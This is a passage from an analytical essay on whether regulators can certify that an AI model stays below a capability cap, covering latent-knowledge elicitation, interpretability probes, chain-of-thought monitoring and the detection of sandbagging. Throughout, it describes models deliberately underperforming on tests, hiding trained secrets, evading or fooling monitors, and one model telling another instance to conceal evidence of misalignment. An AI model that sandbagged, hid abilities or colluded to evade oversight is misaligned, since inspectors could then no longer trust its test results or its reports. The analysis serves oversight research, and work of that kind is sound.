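Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. They agree on every simple case because the person is right in those cases. If the system later fools the camera in a way nobody would notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator, since it reproduces them.

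Better training data does not rule out a reporter that simulates a human observer. One person could operate the vault, try to trick the others, and then supply the true answers. But a reporter could match those answers by simulating a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. If AI assistants taught people more science, the reporter could simulate a better-informed observer. The predictor may still have learned things in training that people, even with AI help, would need far more computation to discover. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as mapping the AI's model of the world onto a person's. For example, the predictor might track what is at each point in space without having any single item that corresponds to "the diamond".

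The report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022. The Alignment Research Center ran a competition for proposals, received 30 from 25 people, and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The general problem remains open.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since given it a mathematical form. In their main example, an AI system reads temperature, rainfall and wind speed from weather reports and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have the same reports but no record of sunshine, so they can't base rewards directly on whether the sun shone. The paper proves that, for idealised agents that act optimally however their environment changes, training based only on feedback about behaviour can't be guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest agent and one that predicts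 the evaluator's verdict earn the same reward throughout training, so the training doesn't favour the honest one.

The paper's title is stronger than this result. The theorem rules out certainty, but honest agents might still be the usual outcome. It also does not rule out training methods that use the model's internals, which much of the practical research has focused on.

### Knowledge, skill and learning on the job

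ELK is about what a model knows, whereas a cap limits what it can do. An AI research assistant might know that a certain training method stops working in large models, but choosing the most informative of 50 possible experiments is a skill. As Barnett and Thiergart warned, an assistant without that skill might still acquire it while in use, for example by reading the records of several hundred earlier experiments.

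A solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would reveal the model's knowledge. It would also expose some of its skills, because inspectors can turn many research decisions into questions of fact, such as which of two training runs will end with the lower error. If the model works out the right answer but deliberately gives a wrong one, a truthful reporter would still give the right one. Inspectors could then score the reporter's answers instead of the model's.

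A reporter can extract an answer only if the model has computed it. The vault's predictor has to determine whether the diamond is gone, because otherwise its predictions about the footage would be wrong. A model that is failing a test on purpose doesn't need to compute the right answer. It can stop working on the problem or follow a fixed rule, which leaves no hidden answer for the reporter to find.

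Inspectors could instead ask the reporter directly whether the model can do frontier research unaided. In its competition, ARC asked only for honest answers to straightforward questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. This question may meet neither condition. People often misjudge their own abilities, and a model that has never run a research project may have no better basis for judging, so an honest answer of "no" could be wrong.

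Skills that a model acquires in use are the hardest to detect by inspecting its internals. Before the assistant reads those several hundred records, its weights don't contain the skill of choosing experiments well, only a general ability to learn from what it reads, which any useful assistant needs. A truthful reporter could at best give the model's own forecast of how well it would choose experiments after reading the records. Inspectors would learn more by giving the assistant the records and testing it again.

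In other ways, certifying a cap is easier than ELK. The vault problem is hard because people never find out whether the diamond was there. When a model tries to build a better AI system, people can measure the result, so the obstacle in Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't arise in the same form.

ARC also looks for methods that work in the worst case, however capable the models become. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. An avoidance plan that holds models at about human level could use a reporter that is reliable only for permitted models and for those slightly above the cap, which inspectors have to recognise and reject.

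### Tools for finding hidden facts

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. The logit lens converts the activations from a middle layer into a prediction of the next word, skipping the later layers.

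*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested several such tools on models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Some of the models gave hints about a secret word, some followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and some answered as if they knew the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, was told what kind of secret to look for and tried to guess it.

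In ordinary conversations, information from the activations usually improved the auditor's guesses a lot. But when someone asked for the secret directly, methods that didn't use the internals worked best. In one, the researchers wrote the opening words of a confession and let the model continue. With this method and a similar one, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Internal tools did less well because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret often isn't in the activations then.

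The team also found that the secrets in its first models had been too easy to detect from the models' internals. It had trained two of the three kinds of model without any unrelated conversation, which filled their activations with traces of the secret. When it mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the tools for inspecting internals became less effective. Model organisms can therefore make inspection look more effective than it would be on a model whose secret is a tiny part of what it has learned.

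In a newer approach, a language model reads the activations and answers questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this on about a million examples of simple tasks, such as judging from the activations whether a review was positive or predicting the words around a passage. They then tested these oracles on models like those in the previous study. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. This is real progress, because the oracles had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, but an inspector relying on one would still have missed the secret word about four times in five.

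An oracle can also learn to omit what it should report. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained some oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, this made them worse at naming the word. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had anything to hide, named it 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for those trained on models hiding the same word. The word was still detectable inside the failing oracles, which had apparently learned not to say it.

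The 94% is far higher than the earlier 21%, but the word was probably easier to find in these models because they had trained only on the word game, while 90% of the earlier models' training data was ordinary chat. The best reader also came from a clean copy of the model, which is more worrying for a certificate. If a frontier model learned to hide an ability during its main training, inspectors may have no earlier version that has the ability and isn't hiding it.

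Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. However, each model supplied both training and test examples, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the model rather than the word.

All these experiments looked for facts, and none of these tools gives an upper limit on a skill. A feature that responds to security flaws in code would show that a model recognises such flaws, which it has to do if its job is to fix them. Whether it could turn a flaw into a working attack depends on how the network combines that feature with many others over a long series of steps.

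### What a model is ready to say

An Anthropic study from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives some evidence on how skills and reportable knowledge differ inside a model. The researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations *h* would alter the activations in the final layer, at the same point in the text and later. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

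*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

Applying *J* to a set of activations gives a ranked list of the words that those activations tend to make the model output, now or later. The words needn't appear in the text. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers.

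The activations the lens picks out account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer, but they have a large effect on what the model can report. In one test, the researchers told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the internal representation of its choice for that of another item. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part the lens could read, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest.

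The model does much of its skilled work outside this part. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood what it read, but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model had therefore been using the property before the question made it reportable.

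An inspector who reads only the reportable part could therefore miss a skill that the model uses automatically. Frontier research presumably needs a lot of deliberate reasoning, and the suppression results suggest that much of this would pass through the part the lens can read. The inspector might then see that reasoning while the model was doing research. But the lens shows only what the model does with the prompts the inspector chose, so the reasoning wouldn't be visible if the model never started doing research on them.

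The lens finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, though some extensions handle longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers say it gives an approximate and incomplete picture of the structure they are studying.

### Proving a limit

A mathematical proof could in principle cover inputs that no inspector has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) contains such proofs for very small networks whose task was to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

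There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Checking them all took about 2⁴⁷ operations and showed that the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then found that the networks attended more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copied whatever they attended to. A proof that used the networks' basic structure needed only about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95% accuracy.

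Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. One that needed about 2²¹ operations guaranteed 70%, and some others guaranteed only about 0.0003%. The guarantees were weak because the researchers couldn't explain parts of the network. In practice these parts looked like harmless noise, but a proof has to cover the case where they do as much damage as possible. When several unexplained parts affect one another, the worst case soon becomes so bad that the guarantee is worthless.

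These are lower bounds on how well a network performs, while a cap needs an upper bound. The method works for any formally defined score, so an inspector could get an upper bound on how often a model succeeds by proving a lower bound on how often it fails. But the proof would have to assume that every unexplained part of the network helps the model succeed as much as possible. Most of a large model is unexplained, so the inspector would have to allow that those parts could do frontier research.

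No one has defined frontier research precisely enough for a proof. The guarantees are also averages over a set of inputs, so a model that had the ability only when given a secret password could have an average success rate close to zero. A certificate would need a bound for each permitted input, or at least a reason to think that nobody will ever use the inputs without one. Checking every input is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 items and prompts 1,000 items long allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts.

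*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge accounts of what networks do, cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further work with this method. It treats the proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a more accurate explanation of the network gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. This may turn out to be the more practical use of the proofs, since Hubinger's understanding-based evaluations lacked any reliable measure of how well developers understand a model, and the tightness of a guarantee can at least be quantified.

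### Worst cases and trained networks

Even with better interpretability, such proofs might not be possible for every network. The inspector has to determine whether any permitted input makes the model show the forbidden ability. Questions of this form can be hard even for a small network, such as one that checks whether a set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions. Determining whether any input makes that network output "yes" means determining whether all the conditions can hold at once, and nobody knows an efficient method that does this in every case. Cryptographic theory also allows for networks with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would find, even with access to every weight.

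*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws sweeping conclusions from this kind of difficulty. It claims that verifying the safety of sufficiently expressive systems takes exponential time and is coNP-complete. For a coNP problem, anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample, such as an input that makes the system misbehave, but there may be no quick way to confirm that none exists. coNP-complete problems are the hardest problems in this class.

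The general point about hardness is sound, but the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. It is a single-author preprint, and the computer check of its main theorems was still in progress in June 2025. Showing that a coNP-complete problem takes exponential time requires further assumptions, which many computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. Even under those assumptions, the result concerns the hardest cases, whereas inspectors only have to deal with the models that developers submit.

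Yao also argues that safe systems are an extremely small fraction of all possible systems. Working pocket calculators are also a tiny fraction of all the possible ways of matching questions to answers, yet manufacturers make them easily because they don't choose designs at random. Another of the theorems implies that no single test can verify the safety of every system, but a regulator doesn't need such a test. It can use one that never passes a dangerous model but is often inconclusive for safe ones, and refuse a permit whenever the result is inconclusive. The public would lose some useful systems as a result. The paper's first option is to limit systems to a level where verification remains feasible, which is close to what an avoidance plan proposes.

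A stronger reply to all these results is that trained networks aren't worst cases. Training finds solutions that it can reach by small improvements, and similar training often leads to similar solutions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to find the largest number in a list, each from a different random starting point, and all of them used the same method. Once the researchers understood one network, they could reuse most of that work on the others. If large models have similar regularities, verifying a trained one could be far easier than verifying an arbitrary network of the same size.

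How far this holds for large models is unknown, and the unexplained noise caused trouble even in tiny ones. The reply is also weaker if a developer has deliberately made a model hard to inspect, for example to hide a forbidden ability from the regulator. Inspectors who had watched the training would have better grounds for ruling that out than inspectors who received only the finished weights.

### Asking a narrower question

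Certifying a cap may not require a full account of the network. Christiano and colleagues point out that in the vault example, people who learn that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without finding out how the theft works or anything else about the AI's mental state. They describe such questions as about plain facts in the world, not about what the AI is trying to do. An inspector of a cap would have to ask the slightly different question of whether the model was trying when it failed.

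The 300 failed tests support a 1% limit on the model's success rate only if it tried every time. If its internals showed that it had tried in at least half the runs, its success rate when trying would be below about 2%. That limit would apply only to those tasks and that way of testing, but the inspector could get it without mapping the network or proving anything about it.

The Jacobian lens can already detect some relevant signs. Anthropic's researchers found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens's output when a model recognised an evaluation, even when the model didn't say so. When they suppressed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had been concealing. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". A model that reasoned its way to a deliberate failure might leave similar traces, even if its written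 reasoning looked innocent.

A clean reading is weaker evidence than a suspicious one. If training had made underperformance automatic, as it probably had for the sandbagging models in the auditing game, the model might fail without any plan that the lens could show. The absence of suspicious words also doesn't show that the model was trying. The inspector would want positive signs of effort, such as intermediate results that a competent attempt would need, but a model that really lacked the ability might not produce those either.

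Inspectors can test a tool before relying on it by telling the model under inspection to underperform and checking whether the tool detects it. This is how the blue team in the auditing game found that its probes didn't work on Oak. A tool that fails this check shouldn't count towards a certificate. Even if it passes, it has only detected underperformance on instruction, and the inspector still needs a reason to think that underperformance for the model's own purposes would look the same inside.

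## Relying on the model's cooperation

Companies and outside testers already depend on a model's effort and honesty when they judge what it can do, both during tests and outside them. In early 2026, Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the autonomous abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 was a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 participants believed that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers when Anthropic followed up.

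METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability, and recommended stricter tests, which it thought were still feasible. The staff presumably judged the model by how well it did the work they gave it. If it had held back in that work, all 16 of them would have underestimated it for the same reason.

### Reading the written reasoning

Leading models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to read than activations, and any plan to fail on purpose may appear in it.

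In November 2025, METR looked for such plans in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR expected the model to recognise its tasks as tests quite easily, and had no good way to rule out deliberate failure. Its staff read 30 transcripts and ran a monitor based on the older GPT-5 over another 51. The monitor flagged seven, and all seven were false alarms. In an earlier check, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

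Only 31 of those 51 transcripts came from AI research tasks, where holding back would lower a capability score. If the model had written about holding back in 12% of such runs, a monitor with the hit rate above would have had only a 5% chance of missing every case. Since the monitor found no cases, the model probably wrote about holding back in fewer than about 12% of these runs.

That is a loose limit, but it would be enough for the earlier calculation from 300 failures. If the model tried in at least 88% of runs, its success rate when trying is below about 1.1%. The calculation works only if the model writes down its decisions to fail and doesn't save deliberate failures for the few long tasks that determine the result. METR called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be.

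There is a technical reason to expect long plans to appear in the text. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before they write the next word. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that any long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) applies this to the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, none of which could carry out long serial reasoning without writing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds experimental support from models that could use clues to answer questions they couldn't otherwise have answered. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor almost always detected this from the text.

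A model can decide to fail with very little reasoning, though. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report makes a similar point about cheating and giving up, which may take little reasoning and which a model could benefit from keeping out of its written reasoning. Preliminary METR results suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitors even with their reasoning turned off. Elaborate deception is harder to keep out of the text. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for catching a model that has to work out how to imitate a weaker one over a long project than for catching one that simply stops early.

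Clean reasoning counts as evidence only if the text also means what it appears to mean and training has not taught the model to make it look innocent. METR couldn't establish the second condition from the transcripts, so it asked OpenAI. OpenAI stated, among other things, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR had not verified these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

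An assessment of this kind depends on both the model's honesty and the developer's. Relying on the developer helps a regulator somewhat, because a regulator can demand training records and punish people for false statements. But developers can also make honest mistakes. METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete a similar checklist for an earlier risk report, and the follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make reasoning harder to monitor. Access is also currently voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used raw reasoning from four companies, and each could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its private information.

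Earlier OpenAI research found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) found that a small amount of fine-tuning raised the average rate at which four models could control their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike those used in the training. The paper suggests that the ability was already latent in the models, though the experiments didn't show that monitors became less effective. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

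The technical argument also depends on the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more steps before writing anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Under a cap, a regulator could refuse to certify any model whose design allows long reasoning that isn't written down.

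### Questions, confessions and offers

Inspectors can also ask a model whether it can run a research programme without help. They can check a "yes" by asking for a demonstration, but a "no" is evidence only if the model can assess its own limits accurately and would have disclosed the ability if it had it.

Suppose a model with the ability has a 20% chance of failing the test and a 20% chance of denying the ability when asked, while a model without the ability always fails and always denies having it. If the two chances were independent, a failure followed by a denial would multiply the odds that the model has the ability by 0.04. But a model that failed on purpose has the same reason to lie when asked. Its chance of denying the ability may be close to 100%, so the denial adds almost no evidence to the failed test. Questions are more useful against ordinary under-elicitation, since a cooperative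 model might mention that it misunderstood the instructions or that one of its tools had stopped working.

Developers can try to train models to be more forthcoming. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers trained GPT-5 on capability tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning. In a quarter of cases, instead of training the model on the task itself, they had it complete the task and then report whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy.

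Trainers could use the same idea to get models to confess to sandbagging, but they would have to know which confessions to reward as true. They can check a confession about a shortcut that shows up in the transcript. If a model fails a research task and says it did its best, they often can't tell whether to reward the answer. Carlsmith warns that rewarding lies people can't detect may give a model motives that lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Training could also produce false confessions of sandbagging, which ordinary models have made in experiments.

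Model organisms are one source of reliable examples, because researchers know when those models are holding back. The resulting confessions would count as evidence about a frontier model only if the habit of confessing carried over from failures that researchers built in to failures the model chose for its own reasons. The model would also have to recognise its own underperformance, which the models in the auditing game may not have done.

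The developer could also offer the model something in return for disclosing an ability, such as a promise to preserve its weights or money for a cause it favours. The reward should be for a demonstration, which would show that the model has the ability without the developer having to trust it. If a claim were enough, a model without the ability could gain by pretending to have it.

Silence is harder to interpret, because it counts against a hidden ability only if a model that had one would know about it, would prefer the offer to whatever it hoped to gain by hiding, and would expect the developer to keep the promise. Developers regularly test models in invented situations, so a model that suspects a test has reason to doubt a generous offer. Suppose, as before, that 5% of models hide a forbidden ability. If half of those would accept the offer, a model that declines has about a 2.6% chance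 of hiding one. If only one in ten would accept, the chance is about 4.5%. Nobody knows the real acceptance rate, and researchers can't learn much about it from models whose aims they chose themselves.

### AI systems that write or grade the tests

Testing a frontier model produces more material than people can read, so testers increasingly use other models to help. Anthropic relied largely on Claude Opus 4.5 to grade how Claude Opus 4.6 responded to some simulated temptations. In the February 2026 system card, Anthropic also disclosed that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, and acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

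A model that writes tests for a capability certificate must be willing and able to include tasks that would expose the forbidden ability. A model that grades the tests must recognise success, even by an unfamiliar method, and must not cover for the model under test. If the grader and the tested model come from the same family, training may have given them the same blind spots. They might also collude. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

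People can check a sample of the grades, but rare errors are easy to miss. Suppose a model succeeds at 5 of 1,000 research tasks, which could be enough to breach a cap, and the grader marks all five as failures. If people recheck 100 randomly chosen grades, they have about a 41% chance of finding any of the errors. They could improve their chances by rechecking attempts that came close to success, as long as the same grader doesn't choose them.

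METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying the models' judgements. METR gave the example of scanning training tasks for incentives to seek power, but the advice applies equally to capability tests. Using different models helps most when their developers use different data and methods.

### The circularity charge

Critics can object to all of this on the grounds that an inspector wants a certificate because the model hasn't yet earned trust. If the certificate includes the model's own account of its limits, the inspector can rely on that account only as far as they already trust the model. An inspector who had good reason to believe the model would hardly need the certificate.

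Inspectors can't rely on a model's bare denial without trusting the model, but some evidence doesn't depend on its word. They can see a demonstration for themselves. They can also use the model's written reasoning as evidence, provided it's true that the model couldn't have done the work without writing it. To go further, they need to rely on something narrower than the model's general good character, or find another basis for trust.

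One way to rely on the model's cooperation is to ask only that it be honest about its abilities. This requires much less than good values, since a model with terrible aims could still answer truthfully about what it can do. Carlsmith also writes that a flawed training process might produce a model that sometimes lies or cheats without producing one that would try to take over the world.

Honesty about abilities is also easier to test than most kinds of honesty. Inspectors could ask a model to predict its best score on several hundred tasks, then train it on demonstrations and compare its new scores with its predictions. If the model repeatedly predicted scores far below those it reached after training, inspectors would have reason to distrust it. A good record is less informative, because a model that hides a single ability, as Oak did in the auditing game, can be truthful about all the others.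 Inspectors who trust a model about the forbidden ability because it was accurate about the tested ones could therefore miss a violation of the cap.

Alternatively, inspectors can have a weaker model, which they have already judged harmless on other grounds, read the new model's transcripts and grade its answers. This doesn't require the new model to be honest, but the earlier judgement must be right and the weaker model must interpret enough of what it reads correctly.

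METR has already used a model it had assessed to help assess a later one. In 2025, it concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, partly because AI systems had reviewed its reasoning and partly because of OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist. METR then used GPT-5 as the monitor for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If GPT-5 had been hiding a tendency to overlook sandbagging, the mistake would have carried over into the second assessment. METR was less concerned about sandbagging because it had other evidence, including scores on other benchmarks and a trend based largely on older models, which the newer model couldn't have influenced. But evidence from older models is of little use for detecting a sudden jump in ability.

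A cap helps because the chain of models checking other models only has to reach the capped level of ability. Building ever more capable systems requires each generation to check a stronger one. Under a cap, certified models can check new ones of about the same ability, although a mistake in the first few certificates could spread to many later ones.

### Using assistants to check more tasks

Carlsmith's 2023 discussion of checkable tasks suggests a more ambitious approach that uses help from untrusted models. It starts with the set of tasks, *S*, that people can check without AI assistance. If training can get models to do their best on those tasks, people can use the models to help check a larger set, *S*⁺, even if the models would rather undermine them. People can then train models on *S*⁺ and use them to help check a still larger set, *S*⁺⁺, and so on.

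For example, once an assistant points out a bug in an experiment's code, a programmer can run the code to confirm it. An assistant trained this way could help people judge long experiments that they would otherwise have to take on faith. They could then train another model on such experiments, rewarding good work more accurately.

This approach is weakest when the assistant reports no bugs, because people can confirm a bug it reports, but a clean report might mean that the code is sound or that the assistant missed or hid something. The failed test raised the same problem. Each enlargement of *S* assumes that the assistant would have reported any serious faults.

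Inspectors can estimate how reliably an AI assistant reports faults by planting some and counting how many it finds. If it finds 95 of 100, they have some idea of its hit rate, at least for the kinds of faults people think to plant. An assistant that could tell planted faults from natural ones might report only the planted ones. Inspectors could make that harder by using real bugs that the original programmers never published and had fixed before the assistant's training data was collected, and by having assistants from different developers check the same code.

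Carlsmith's hypothesis allows for rare exceptions, and the recursion can carry them into later rounds. Suppose there are four rounds, each with an independent 5% chance that people accept a task they wrongly think they can check. The chance of at least one such mistake is then about 19%. The rounds aren't independent, though, since people use the results of one to train and check the assistants for the next. If people miss a fault in the first round, later assistants could learn to miss the same kind. Later assistants might also catch earlier mistakes, but only if people recheck work they have already accepted.

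A low cap needs few rounds because people can check the final result of human-level AI research themselves. They would mainly need assistants to judge the intermediate steps, such as whether an experiment was well chosen, and could compare some of those judgements with the experiment's results. With a cap far above the level of human experts, they could make fewer such comparisons, and an error in an early round could pass through many later ones before anyone noticed.

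## Certifying only systems too weak to deceive a test

An inspector needs a model's cooperation only if the model can withhold it. A spelling checker can't do badly on a test on purpose, so its inspector doesn't need to consider its motives. An avoidance plan could try to set the cap low enough that no permitted system can hide its capabilities. Inspectors could then take test results more or less at face value.

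Certifying only systems too weak to deceive a test would save a lot of work. Clymer, in Redwood Research's post on when capability elicitation bounds risk, points out that models underperform for several reasons. Some avoid anything that looks harmful, and some imitate what a person would do when they could do better. These habits show up in many kinds of task, so developers can usually remove them by training a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies with every request. But a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on only a few strategically important tasks, which this general training may never touch. If a model can't sandbag, Clymer thinks prompting the helpful-only version is probably enough. Inspectors then wouldn't need to train the model on the forbidden ability, which might produce a copy that exceeds the cap.

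A low cap doesn't ensure that the systems being tested are too weak to deceive inspectors. A strong system can imitate a weak one, so a low score doesn't show that a system is too weak to have faked it. Inspectors need some other reason to think the system is weak.

### Signs that a model isn't sandbagging

Clymer describes three kinds of evidence that a model is too weak to deceive a test. One is that the model can't come up with the idea of deliberately doing badly. Most people would think of it easily. For example, a prisoner whose warden invites him to attempt an escape, to see how clever he is, probably won't try very hard. Clymer judged that language models at the time were barely on the edge of this kind of reasoning and couldn't do it reliably, though nobody had studied the question rigorously.

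That judgement is out of date for the strongest models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to evade monitors, and Jang and colleagues saw frontier models reason about suppressing their own exploration. An older or smaller model might still be unable to think of underperforming on purpose. Even then, the evidence would apply only to models that have to work out the strategy for themselves. A model can also be trained to sandbag, as the red team trained Cedar and Oak to do in the auditing game.

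Scores that follow earlier trends are also some evidence against sandbagging. Suppose testers expect a model to score 60% on a set of research tasks, based on earlier models, and their typical prediction error is 4 points. A score of 45% would be very surprising. But if the typical error is 12 points and errors follow a bell curve, about one in ten models would score that low without sandbagging. Clymer acknowledges that many abilities are hard to predict.

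Trends help only if the earlier models showed their full ability. If real ability grew by 12 points a generation and each model showed only 10 points of growth, the scores would still follow a smooth line, but after five generations they would be 10 points too low. Trends can also shift for reasons other than deception. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's general capability index placed the model on the trend line of the company's Mythos models, above the line for the company's earlier models. If a later model landed on the old line, inspectors would have to work out whether it was weaker or deliberately underperforming.

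The last kind of evidence Clymer describes is the pattern of right and wrong answers. Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that solved hard problems but missed easy ones would look odd. Clymer cites work by Weij and colleagues that found such patterns can make sandbagging extremely easy to detect. This evidence could also fail for a model like Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of a weaker model.

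These signs put a sandbagging model in a dilemma. If it hides only a few abilities, the gaps stand out against everything else it does well, but if it hides many, ordinary training is more likely to correct the behaviour. For example, people would notice if a model that usually writes good code put an unusual number of bugs into important safety research. If it were bad at research in general, a large team of engineers would be trying to improve it. Clymer thinks a model can escape the dilemma more easily when nobody knows how good it should be at something, such as fooling probes.

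A cap on AI research could also make the dilemma easier to escape. Developers now want their models to be as good at research as possible, so they work against any general underperformance. Under a cap, a developer would lose its permit if its model got too good, so its engineers would have less reason to investigate a low research score. The regulator would have to replace the market pressure to find and fix underperformance.

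### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and awareness

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on the model's inability to cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. They argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as the most skilled people's and at least basic situational awareness to cause such harm. They tested Gemini on proxy tasks for each and concluded that it didn't have both.

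*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the argument for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent, divides situational awareness into three parts. The model must know facts about language models and their deployment, be able to relate those facts to its objectives, and seek information about its own deployment and oversight.

The argument works if the model lacks either stealth or awareness, so it can survive an error about one of them. Suppose an inspector is 80% confident that a model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the inspector can be 96% confident that the model doesn't have both. But if the same mistake could undermine both judgements, as it would if the model failed both sets of tests on purpose, confidence could be as low as 80%.

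In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report on a three-month outside review of the Google DeepMind case. They praised the case's clear structure and open-source tests. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number, and Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging.

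The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The outage required no stealth, because the update went out through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed. This counts against arguing that a model is safe to deploy because it is incapable of stealth. It matters less for a capability certificate, which only needs to show that the model couldn't have fooled the test.

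But fooling a capability test probably takes less stealth than Google DeepMind's threshold requires. A model that sabotages a company's code has to hide the damage from people who use and inspect that code. A model that sandbags may only have to give a plausible wrong answer. It might also recognise a test from the prompt, without seeking information about its oversight. A system could therefore fall well short of top human stealth and still sandbag.

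The inability part of the safety case now looks outdated, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*, published in August 2026, expects any future version to drop it. Newer tests of similar abilities have also had problems. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes two that Anthropic used in early 2026. One tested whether the model could choose the best frequency for taking harmful one-off actions, but Anthropic had too little confidence in its own elicitation to rely on the result. The other, SHADE-Arena, gave the model a harmful side task. Earlier models tended to give themselves away by mentioning the side task in their reasoning. Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this but did worse in the other two conditions. Anthropic was confident that the lower score was real, but Zvi was suspicious of it and objected more generally that a model has an incentive to fail tests like these.

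### Hiding the ability to hide

Zvi's objection raises the same regress as gradient hacking, because a model that can sandbag may also sandbag the test for that ability.

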